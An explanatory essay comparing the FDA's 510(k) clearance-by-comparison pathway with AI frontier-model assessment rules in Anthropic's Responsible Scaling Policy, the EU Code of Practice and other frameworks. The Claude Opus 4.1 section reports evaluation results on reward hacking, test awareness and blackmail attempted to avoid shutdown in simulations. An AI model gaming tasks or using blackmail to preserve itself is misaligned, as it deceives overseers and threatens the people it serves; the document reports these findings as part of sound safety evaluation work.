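# Approval by comparison with an earlier product: the FDA's 510(k) pathway and the assessment of new AI models

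## How a medical device is cleared by comparison with an earlier one

Most of the medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews reach the American market through the 510(k) pathway. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it issues a 510(k) clearance, which allows the manufacturer to market the device. The pathway is named after the section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act under which manufacturers notify the agency before they start selling a device.

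Some AI developers follow a similar rule, relying on an earlier model's safety assessment for a new model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, also allows this under certain conditions. The device pathway is much older, dating from 1976, and half a century of clearances, recalls, lawsuits and official reviews shows how approval by comparison works in practice.

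### Device classes and routes to market

US law defines a medical device, roughly, as an article that is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and that does not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism, as a drug does. Tongue depressors, pacemakers, blood tests and some software are all devices. By 2014 the FDA had issued more than 1,800 regulations classifying generic types of device, as the lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro noted in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014), a defence of the 510(k) pathway.

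Before the Medical Device Amendments became law on 28 May 1976, the FDA generally did not review devices before they went on sale. The amendments required the agency to sort every type of device into one of three classes according to the control it needs. Class I devices, such as the thin tube that delivers oxygen through a patient's nose, need only the "general controls" that apply to all devices, such as registration with the FDA, good manufacturing practice and reports of adverse events. Class II devices, such as kidney dialysis systems, need more control, and regulators know enough about them to write "special controls", which include performance standards, patient registries and guidelines on testing. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, sustain life, matter greatly for preventing harm to health or may pose an unreasonable risk, and nobody knows enough about them to write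 adequate special controls.

A device can reach the market by four routes, depending on its class and whether it has a predicate. Most Class I devices and some Class II devices are exempt from review before sale. A device of low or moderate risk that has a predicate goes through the 510(k) pathway. If such a device has no predicate, the manufacturer can request De Novo classification, in which the FDA decides whether general and special controls would give reasonable assurance that the new type of device is safe and effective. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective, typically with a clinical trial. The PMA process usually includes a review by outside experts and a factory inspection.

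The law places a new device in Class III by default. If the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to a Class II device, the clearance permits its sale and moves it into Class II, where it is subject to the same controls as its predicate.

More devices enter the market through the exempt route than through any other. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an Institute of Medicine committee put the share at 67%, with about a third entering through 510(k) clearance and 1% through PMA. Newer figures cover only the devices that the FDA reviews. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the agency received 4,151 510(k) submissions, 69 De Novo requests and 90 PMA applications (including major supplements to existing approvals), according to its annual performance report to Congress. About 96% of these were 510(k)s. The trade publication MedTech Dive (2026) reported a similar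 balance among devices authorised in the first half of 2026.

The routes also have very different fees. Those below, from the FDA's current schedule, *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, apply from October 2026 to September 2027.

| Route | What the manufacturer must show | Submissions, fiscal 2025 | Authorisations, January–June 2026 | Standard fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | 4,151 | 1,669 | $28,653 |
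| De Novo | Controls are sufficient for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device | 69 | 14 | $191,020 |
| PMA | Reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective | 90 | 23 | $636,732 |

Small businesses pay a quarter of these amounts, and about half of all 510(k) submitters qualify for the reduced rate, according to the FDA fact sheet *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. The fact sheet covers a draft agreement that would lower the fees starting in fiscal 2028.

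The FDA aims to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 days, 70% of De Novo requests within 150 days, and 90% of PMAs within 180 days, or 320 days if an advisory committee takes part. These are "FDA days", which exclude the time a manufacturer spends answering the agency's questions, so total times are longer. The FDA told Congress that 510(k)s submitted in fiscal 2024 took 139 days on average, against a goal of 124. PMAs from the same year without an advisory committee took 320 days, 171 with the agency and 149 with the companies, according to FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). For decisions in the first half of 2026, MedTech Dive reported averages of about 156 days for 510(k)s and 599 for PMAs, though a few outliers raised the PMA figure. By any of these figures, a company that can find a usable predicate saves months of review. It also saves more than $600,000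 in fees, not counting the cost of a clinical trial.

### How a transitional measure became the main route

According to the Institute of Medicine, Congress intended the 510(k) process as a short-term way to let new devices reach the market while the FDA classified the old ones. Manufacturers already on the market in 1976 could keep selling their devices, but without a provision for newcomers, a competitor with a nearly identical product would have faced full premarket approval. The 1976 Act therefore let manufacturers sell a new device on the same terms as a pre-1976 device if the two were substantially equivalent and the FDA received 90 days' notice.

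The rest of the scheme then stalled. Classifying the existing device types took 14 years, and most of the performance standards that Congress had expected to govern Class II devices never appeared. The Act had not defined substantial equivalence, and the FDA did not publish a working definition until 1986, ten years into the programme.

The word "predicate" once had a narrower meaning. In the FDA's older flowchart, *510(k) "Substantial Equivalence" Decision-Making Process*, a predicate is a device from before the 1976 Act or a later one that the agency had moved to a lower class. A manufacturer could compare its product with a newer device, but the FDA asked for more information if the link between that device and a predicate was unclear. Chains of comparison therefore already existed, but each had to lead back to a device with its own classification.

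The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 removed that requirement. Since then, a device that the FDA cleared after 1976 can serve as a predicate, and nobody has to trace its ancestry. Congress had written into the statute predicate chains, in which each device is cleared by comparison with an earlier one. Shapiro considers this an improvement because reviewers no longer had to compare every device with the technology of 1976. A reviewer can also clear the tenth device in a chain by comparing it with the ninth, even if the file doesn't mention the first. The same Act put the FDA's definition of substantial equivalence into law and confirmed that the agency may ask for clinical data.

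Congress changed the evidence rules in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, which also exempted most Class I devices from 510(k) review and required the FDA to exempt Class II devices where review was unnecessary. The Act introduced the "least burdensome" rule. When a new device differs technologically from its predicate, the FDA may request only the information it needs to judge equivalence, and it must consider the least burdensome way for the manufacturer to supply it. Under the current text, which Congress amended in 2012, necessary information means the minimum that would support a decision, and the standard for equivalence is unchanged. A reviewer who wants a clinical trial therefore needs a reason why less burdensome evidence would not be enough.

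### The decision, step by step

Under the statute, a new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate if it has the same intended use and the same technological characteristics. A device with the same intended use but different technological characteristics also qualifies if the manufacturer's information shows that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014) turns these criteria into a sequence of questions for the agency's reviewers.

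They begin by asking whether the predicate is legally marketed. A predicate can be:

- a device that was on the market before 28 May 1976 and does not require a PMA;
- a device that the FDA has moved from Class III to Class II or Class I;
- a device that already has a 510(k) clearance;
- a device that entered through De Novo classification, which an FDA slide presentation lists alongside the other three.

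The Institute of Medicine found that most predicates, the earlier devices used for comparison, are either pre-1976 devices or devices that were themselves cleared through 510(k). A device with premarket approval cannot be a predicate. Neither can a device that the FDA has taken off the market on its own initiative, or one that a court has found to be misbranded or adulterated. A predicate can be any age, and critics have proposed tighter limits on which devices can be used.

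A manufacturer may cite several predicates as long as they all have the same intended use as the new device. For example, the maker of a dialysis catheter could cite one earlier catheter with a similar external part and another with a similar tip. The manufacturer may not "split" the predicate by taking the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different use. It can, however, borrow a test method from a device that is not a predicate, which the FDA calls a "reference device". In one of the guidance's examples, the maker of a coated artificial knee compares it with another knee and uses an artificial hip with the same coating to support the way it tests the coating.

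The FDA next considers the device's intended use, meaning its general purpose. This is broader than the "indications for use", which name the disease and the patients and can change without changing the intended use. For example, a bone plate for fractures at the middle and the ends of long bones has the same intended use as a plate for the middle only. But a surgical tool used on external injuries may have a new intended use when its maker proposes it for use inside a body cavity, because the FDA did not have to consider the risk of infection there in its earlier review. Findings of a new intended use are uncommon and were the basis for about 10% of the FDA's refusals.

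If the two devices have the same use, reviewers compare their technology, such as materials, design and energy source. If they find no significant change, the new device is substantially equivalent and the review ends. Many reviews continue past this step because identical devices are rare.

The next question is whether the technological differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The guidance defines a different question as one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. A laser instrument for dissecting embryos fails this test if its predicate is mechanical, because nobody had to ask how heat from a mechanical tool affects an embryo. The artificial knee passes even though its coating is chemically new, because the FDA would ask of any coated knee whether the coating is compatible with the body and whether it affects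 how the implant stays in place. The result depends largely on how generally the reviewer words the question, since "Does it damage the embryo?" would apply to both the blade and the laser. The FDA acknowledged that it rarely rejects a device at this step.

Reviewers consider performance data only after this. They first ask whether the methods for testing the differences are acceptable, then whether the results demonstrate equivalence.

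If the FDA refuses clearance because the device lacks a predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, the device stays in Class III, and its maker must seek premarket approval (PMA) or, where the risk allows, De Novo classification. If the FDA refuses only because the data were insufficient, the manufacturer can submit a new 510(k) with better data.

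### How often the evidence is clinical

Most 510(k) submissions contain performance data, most of which do not come from patients. The FDA starts with the evidence that takes the least effort to produce, considering first whether a description of the materials and design is enough, which it seldom is. It then looks to bench tests (such as measurements of wear, burst pressure or sterility) or software validation, and after those to animal studies and tests of biological compatibility. It requests clinical data only as a last resort, and in 2014 it said it did so for under 10% of submissions. That figure is now twelve years old and covers only the office that reviewed most devices other than diagnostic tests and imaging equipment. Submissions for products that safeguard the blood supply, which another FDA centre handles, typically do include clinical data.

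The FDA may ask for clinical data whenever it judges them necessary, and the guidance describes when it usually does so. One case is when a new device's technology differs too much from the earlier device's for bench tests to show whether the two are equivalent, but not enough to disqualify it. Another is when a device's performance depends on how and where people use it, so laboratory tests cannot reproduce the ways similar devices have failed. A third is when a manufacturer changes how software analyses a patient's anatomy or physiology. The new version may then need testing on patients to show that it performs as the old one did.

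### A clearance from start to finish

The 2014 guidance applies every question in the review to one hypothetical device, a blood glucose meter sold without a prescription. The meter's manufacturer names a legally marketed glucose meter as the predicate, and the two have the same intended use. The manufacturer has not shown that the technology is the same, so the review turns to the differences. They raise no new kind of question, because the question for both meters is how accurately they measure glucose.

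For the data, the manufacturer compares the new meter's readings with those of a validated laboratory instrument, which provides an objective measurement and was also used to establish the predicate's accuracy. It does not simply check one meter against the other, because meters of this type have a fairly large built-in error. If the new meter comes as close to the laboratory values as the predicate does, the FDA finds the two equivalent. In this example the new meter does not have to be more accurate than the predicate, although special controls for a type of device can add a fixed minimum.

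Medical AI goes through the same sequence. In 2018 the FDA granted De Novo classification to ContaCT, software that searches brain scans for signs of a blocked large vessel and alerts a stroke specialist. Makers of later stroke-detection software could then name ContaCT as their predicate. A rival program with the same purpose would have a different algorithm and so different technology, but the main question would be the same as for ContaCT, namely how often it misses a stroke or sounds a false alarm. Tests on scans with known diagnoses can measure this for both programs.

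In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA says that a device with AI can be substantially equivalent to a predicate without AI if the two have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. By the end of 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices across all routes, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL.

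### What a clearance establishes, and what happens when a device fails

The Supreme Court considered the legal weight of a clearance in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed, and she sued its maker, Medtronic, over a defective lead, the wire that connects the pacemaker to the heart. Medtronic argued that federal device law overrode her state-law claims. The Court let the suit proceed, in part because the FDA had cleared the lead as equivalent to earlier ones and had not required its particular design for safety reasons. In 2011, an Institute of Medicine committee summarised the position of both the Court and the FDA as being that a finding of equivalence establishes only that the new device is as safe and effective as its predicate. How much assurance that gives depends on what was known about the predicate, and the committee's conclusion on this point became the best-known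 criticism of the pathway.

However, the lead in that case dated from 1982, eight years before Congress added "as safe and effective" to the definition. The FDA now says its review relies in part on an earlier determination of reasonable assurance that the predicate is safe and effective. Shapiro goes further and argues that cleared devices meet the same legal standard as those with premarket approval, based on different evidence.

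When a device on the market is faulty, the usual remedy is a recall, in which the manufacturer corrects or withdraws the product. Manufacturers start almost all recalls themselves, and the FDA then assigns each one a class. Class I, the most serious, is for devices that have a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II is for devices that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have a remote chance of causing serious harm. Class III is for faults that are unlikely to harm anyone. These classes are unrelated to the device classes, in which Class I is the lowest risk. Fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year are subject to a Class I or Class II recall, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. That annual rate does not show how many devices fail over their whole time in use, or whether the faults came from their predicates,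 which researchers have studied separately.

### The corresponding terms in AI

The FDA defines an AI model as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from new input data. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It can write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, so it lacks the single intended use that a 510(k) review is based on. A safety evaluation is a test, by the developer or an outside group, of whether a model could do serious harm. For example, evaluators may test whether it can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, whether it deceives its users or evades their control, and whether its safeguards hold up against people trying to defeat them. A full assessment is a complete set of these evaluations that doesn't rely on an earlier model's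 results. The release decision is whether to make a model available, to whom and with which safeguards. The FDA decides whether a medical device that needs clearance may go on sale. The developer of an AI model usually makes the release decision, and often also decides whether the new model needs a full assessment or is close enough to an earlier one, the reference model, to do without.

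## Where new AI models are already judged against earlier ones

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, allowed about a month for a full assessment of a frontier model, and the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Because assessments take this long and new versions of a model can follow each other within a few months, developers and lawmakers have written rules on when a new model differs enough from an earlier one to need a new assessment.

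### Anthropic's rule until February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied the company's safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed stricter protections against misuse and theft, known as the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard.

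Anthropic carried out what it called a comprehensive assessment to find out how close a model was to a threshold. Staff had to map the most likely ways the model could cause a catastrophe and run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the skills to do so. They tested versions without safety training, because refusals may hide what a model can do. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next assessment. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the evidence was good enough.

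Many models could skip all this. Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment, which served only to establish whether the new model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. It counted as notably more capable if at least one of these was true:

- its performance on automated tests in risk-relevant fields had improved by the equivalent of four times the effective compute or more;
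- six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

If neither was true, the policy required no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a full assessment.

Effective compute measures a gain in performance by the amount of extra training that would have produced it. Suppose a developer trains a model with twice the computation of the reference model and a better algorithm. If the new model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the old design would have with four times the computation, effective compute has risen fourfold, and a full assessment is due. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of data, but described the method as an open research question. It had no such measure for improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning or better prompting, so it counted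 those in calendar months.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the period in its policy from three months to six, explaining that the shorter period had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that it had once missed the three-month deadline by three days.

The rule's choice of reference model mattered as much as the size of the permitted difference. Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had fully assessed, which was not necessarily the last one it had released. It would therefore compare a series of small updates with the same model until one exceeded the permitted difference. Under the 510(k) pathway, by contrast, a manufacturer can compare its device with one that the FDA cleared a year earlier through the same kind of comparison.

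### The case of Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic applied the rule when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. It had fully assessed the previous version, Claude Opus 4, for release in May, so six months had not passed. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), a supplement to its safety report on the Claude 4 models, states that the new model did not meet the fourfold criterion either, though Anthropic published no effective-compute figure that would let outsiders check this. The policy therefore required no new evaluations, and Opus 4.1 went on sale with the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.

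Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 anyway, to track its capabilities and to check the assumption that little had changed. For dangerous capabilities it used only automated tests. It left out both trials that measure how much a model helps human participants and sessions in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It also skipped tests on which earlier models had already reached the top of the scale. Government partners had tested Opus 4 before its release, but Anthropic did not ask them to test Opus 4.1 because it considered their earlier findings still relevant. Anthropic tested responses to harmful requests in English only.

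| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to requests that violate the usage policy | 97.27% | 98.76% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Creative biology score | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Virology task with viral sequence design, score | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Reward hacking on coding tasks prone to it | 9% | 12% |
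| Reward hacking on impossible tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Reward hacking on impossible tasks, with an instruction not to | 19% | 18% |

The clearest improvement is in the first row, where the rate of harmful responses fell from 2.73% to 1.24%, well outside the margins of error. Most of the other differences are small, and some are improvements while others are declines.

Reward hacking means meeting the wording of a task but not its purpose, for example by writing a program that just prints the answer a test expects. The two models had the same average rate of reward hacking across all of Anthropic's tests, but Opus 4.1 did slightly worse on some of them, so the company concluded that it might be somewhat more likely to reward hack in ordinary use.

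Anthropic also ran what it called a lightweight check of Opus 4.1's behaviour. An automated auditor based on Opus 4 generated 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, mostly in extreme scenarios. Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. It also gave slightly more signs of suspecting a test, which Anthropic found concerning because it could make the results less valid. In another simulation, where blackmail was the only way for a model to keep itself running, both models attempted it at high rates, so Anthropic reported no significant difference between them.

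The comparison also depended on accurate figures for Opus 4. Anthropic originally reported that Opus 4 hacked 5% of the impossible tasks when told not to, but corrected this to 19% in the addendum. Opus 4.1's rate of 18% would have looked like a serious deterioration from the original 5%.

Anthropic made all these decisions about its own product. No regulator cleared Opus 4.1, and the policy would have let the company release it without the extra tests for dangerous capabilities.

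### What replaced the rule

By early 2026 Anthropic was also using comparison with an earlier model as a reason for additional reporting. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. It was finding it hard to rule out that its models could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, which was one of its thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but it still published the promised report.

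Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the fourfold and six-month criteria. Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some it uses only internally. Whether a new model needs its own analysis between reports depends on how it compares with earlier models. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to publish an analysis if it released a model "significantly more capable" than any in the latest Risk Report, and had to explain in it how the new model changed the report's conclusions.

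Anthropic revised this trigger in May. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, a new model meets the trigger only if it is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks the company has already analysed publicly, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another document. The relevant risks are the production of chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research.

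The revision can change whether a new model needs its own analysis. Suppose a Risk Report in March covers model A. In May, Anthropic releases model B, which is significantly more capable than A, and publishes an analysis of it. In June, it releases model C, which is only slightly better than B. Under version 3.0, C needs its own analysis because it is compared only with A. Under version 3.4, it does not, because it is also compared with B.

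For models in internal use, Anthropic compares risks instead of capabilities. If it determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

Neither version defines "significantly". Under the old rule an outsider could at least have asked for the effective-compute figure, whereas the new rule rests on Anthropic's judgement alone. The new policy is stricter in one respect, because the next Risk Report must cover publicly available models that fall below the threshold, which previously escaped analysis. A model released just after a report's cut-off date could wait about seven months for this, since the cut-off can be 30 days before publication and the next report may come six months after publication. The model would have a system card in the meantime.

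Williams and Freund viewed version 3.0 fairly positively, largely because the Risk Reports make the company's reasoning more visible, but they objected that the system still relies mostly on self-reporting. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above a very high threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance structure, has also been able to request a review.

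### The exemption in the EU Code

Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly, risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm in the EU. Developers who sign the Code must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

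Before releasing a model, a signatory normally has to identify its systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether it is acceptable and add safeguards if it is not. The signatory documents this in a Model Report for the European AI Office. Appendix 2 relaxes some of these duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", which the signatory compares with a "safe reference model". The signatory compares the two models one risk at a time, so a model may qualify for the relaxed duties on manipulation but not on cyberattacks.

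A model can serve as a safe reference model for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment process with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has all the information it would need to carry out the full process itself, including the model's parameters.
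- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition resembles the 510(k) rule for devices from before 1976. An older model can become a reference without proof that it went through an assessment like the Code's, as long as it meets the other two conditions. However, a new model must not be noticeably more capable than its reference, so models from before July 2025 become less useful as references for frontier developers as capabilities rise. They remain useful for smaller and cheaper models.

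A new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three further conditions:

- After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
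- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The Code does not specify which benchmarks are "relevant". *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the chapter's vice-chairs, has more specific wording, under which the benchmarks must measure both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The edition carries a notice that the official documents prevail where the two differ.

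Suppose Anthropic had wanted to use Opus 4 as the reference model for Opus 4.1. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so it would have met the date condition. But Opus 4.1 solved 18 hacking challenges, while Opus 4 solved 16. For the risk of cyberattacks, Anthropic would have had to argue that this was a minor increase with no material effect.

#### What the exemption removes

A developer that successfully claims the exemption no longer has to:

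- have independent external evaluators test the model for the risk in question;
- give independent evaluators free access to the model after release to study that risk;
- send the AI Office an updated Model Report every six months, a duty that otherwise applies to its most capable models;
- publish a summary of the Model Report.

The exemption from six-monthly updates applies only if the model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the developer has identified. A developer whose models all qualify also does not have to publish a summary of its general safety framework.

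The developer's other duties remain, including assessing the model internally, applying safeguards and reporting serious incidents. Its Model Report must explain how the two models meet the conditions and why no outside evaluator took part. The exemption mainly removes outside scrutiny, whereas Anthropic's old rule allowed the company to skip its own full assessment.

A developer does not need the AI Office to approve the comparison before the model goes on sale. The developer normally sends the Model Report by the day of release, but if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report first, it may send the full version up to 15 working days later.

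#### When a reference model fails

A model can lose its status as a safe reference, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another suitable reference. If it finds none, it must apply all the Code's requirements to the newer model and complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped or reduced. The developer may also have to update the newer model's report sooner if a serious incident involving the reference model undermines the case that the newer model's risks are acceptable.

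The Code does not state whether a model that used the exemption can later become a reference. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full process, and the more natural reading is that an exempted model has not. The six-month rule requires the developer to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which implies that the model had not completed it before. This reading also fits the Code's instruction to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing risk. If this reading is correct, a predicate chain cannot form, because every exempted model must be compared directly with one that completed the full process or predates the Code. A developer could argue instead that the exemptions are part of the full process, so a model that used them has completed it.

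### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and California

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical triggers. In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2023), OpenAI promised new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind, in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both compute thresholds differed from Anthropic's, which was a fourfold increase.

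Both companies later replaced the numbers with descriptions, as Anthropic did. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but covers incremental updates only if their capabilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount. Under its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind assesses the first release of a new frontier model and reassesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The developer decides what counts as "meaningful" or "material".

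California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, uses a similar phrase. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The state can enforce this duty, but the Act doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer sets its own test for when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, and must explain that test in its safety framework.

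In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such use can begin before any public release. Applying the rule would require someone to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last.

### The 510(k) test beside its AI counterparts

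The table compares the 510(k) test with the two most detailed AI rules. For Anthropic, "old" means the rule in version 2.2 of its policy and "new" means the rule in version 3.4.

| Part of the test | 510(k) pathway | Anthropic | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted reference | A legally marketed device, including one cleared by comparison | Old: the last fully assessed model. New: all models whose relevant risks it has analysed publicly | A model from before 10 July 2025, or one that has completed the full process |
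| Same purpose | Same intended use | No counterpart | No materially different risk scenario |
| Differences in design | Must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness | No separate test | No known difference that could materially increase the risk |
| Usual evidence | Bench tests, with clinical data in a minority of cases | Old: automated tests and elapsed time. New: not specified | Lightweight benchmarks and knowledge of both models |
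| Permitted gap | Must be as safe and effective as the predicate | Old: less than four times the effective compute and less than six months of improvements. New: not "significantly more capable" | Minor capability increases with no material increase in risk |
| Who decides | The FDA, before sale | Anthropic | The developer, which justifies its decision to the AI Office |
| Benefit of passing | Permission to sell without premarket approval | Old: no full assessment. New: no separate analysis before the next Risk Report | No external evaluation for that risk, and fewer reporting duties |
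| Can a product that passed become a reference? | Yes | Old: only after its own full assessment. New: once Anthropic has publicly analysed its risks | Probably not, but the text is unclear |
| If the reference proves unsafe | New devices cannot cite it if the FDA has removed it from the market | No specific rule | Six months to find another reference or meet all requirements |

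## The case for judging by comparison

The rules for medical devices and those for AI models cover very different products, but their defenders rely on the same short argument:

1. The reference product is acceptably safe.
2. The new product differs from it only in ways that are small and well understood.
3. Therefore the new product is acceptably safe.

The argument holds only if a small, well-understood difference cannot turn an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one. Its defenders believe that a reviewer can usually check the two premises with much less effort than testing the conclusion directly, and often with more evidence. The FDA allows a device's technology to differ more than slightly from its predicate's. Under its 2014 guidance, which Shapiro quotes, the manufacturer must supply more evidence when the differences that may affect safety or effectiveness are larger.

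### Shapiro's defence of the 510(k) pathway

Shapiro compares the pathway to the common law, in which judges decide each case in light of earlier ones. Each clearance becomes a precedent, and technology advances through a series of linked comparisons. He argues that this makes review efficient, predictable and adaptable.

Shapiro illustrates the efficiency of comparison with a company that adds a new feature to an existing type of device and supplies laboratory and animal data to show that the feature does no harm. Once the FDA has cleared the device, a competitor with a variant of the feature may need data only on how the two versions differ. Reviewers can then concentrate on that difference, which Shapiro calls the "delta", instead of treating the feature as new each time.

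One critic had objected that companies were designing tests to show equivalence, a question that matters little outside the 510(k) process. Shapiro replies that testing should focus on the differences between the new device and the earlier one. For most low- and moderate-risk devices, he argues, engineers can examine compatibility with the body, electrical safety, mechanical performance and sterility separately, then combine the results with earlier findings and tests of the whole device. Much of his defence depends on this claim, but separate tests could miss problems that arise when parts are combined. If a new coating changed how an artificial joint wore, for example, only a test of the complete implant would reveal it.

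Under premarket approval (PMA), the FDA may not use the data behind one company's approval to assess another company's device unless the first company agrees in writing, which it seldom does without payment or a licensing deal. Each manufacturer therefore has to supply all the evidence for its own device. The company and the FDA also have to agree on what results would be good enough, which often takes up a significant part of the review. Under 510(k), the predicate provides that standard from the start. Shapiro accepts that PMA's extra burden may be justified for Class III devices, but not for others.

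Judging by comparison makes review more predictable because the FDA cannot simply disregard an earlier clearance. A company can study past decisions and estimate which tests it will need before it spends money on development. Reviewers still have some freedom, as Shapiro points out. When Cytori Therapeutics compared its devices for extracting stem cells from fat with devices for blood and bone marrow, the FDA decided that the type of tissue was part of the intended use and refused clearance, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013. The case supports Shapiro's point, but it also shows that a company can misjudge how reviewers will read a precedent. Shapiro himself complains that the public database of clearances is hard to search and that manufacturers write deliberately vague summaries for it.

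To show that the system adapts, he examined 200 clearances from 2013 and 2014. The manufacturers had cited 393 predicates with a median age of 53 months, although the law allowed predicates that were decades old. Companies have a reason to choose a recent predicate, because an older one usually means a larger technological gap and so more testing. A written technical standard, by contrast, starts to go out of date once a committee adopts it.

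### The FDA's aims and the industry's reply in 2011

When the FDA commissioned the Institute of Medicine's review of the 510(k) process, it asked whether the process met its aims of protecting patients optimally and promoting innovation in support of public health (National Law Review, 2011). Judged by both aims, a slow device review harms health as well as costing money, because patients wait longer for better devices.

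The Institute's committee recommended replacing the pathway. NEJM (2011), a blog of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, noted that the device industry had begun attacking the report even before its release in July 2011. Stephen Ubl, then head of the industry association AdvaMed, said that Congress and the administration should not seriously consider the conclusions. *IOM Device Report Gets Strong Response* (2011) quotes him calling the proposed replacement "untried, unproven and unspecified" and saying that numerous studies had shown the existing process to be "overwhelmingly safe". John Smith, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, told the trade magazine MD+DI that the committee had ignored 35 years of successful use.

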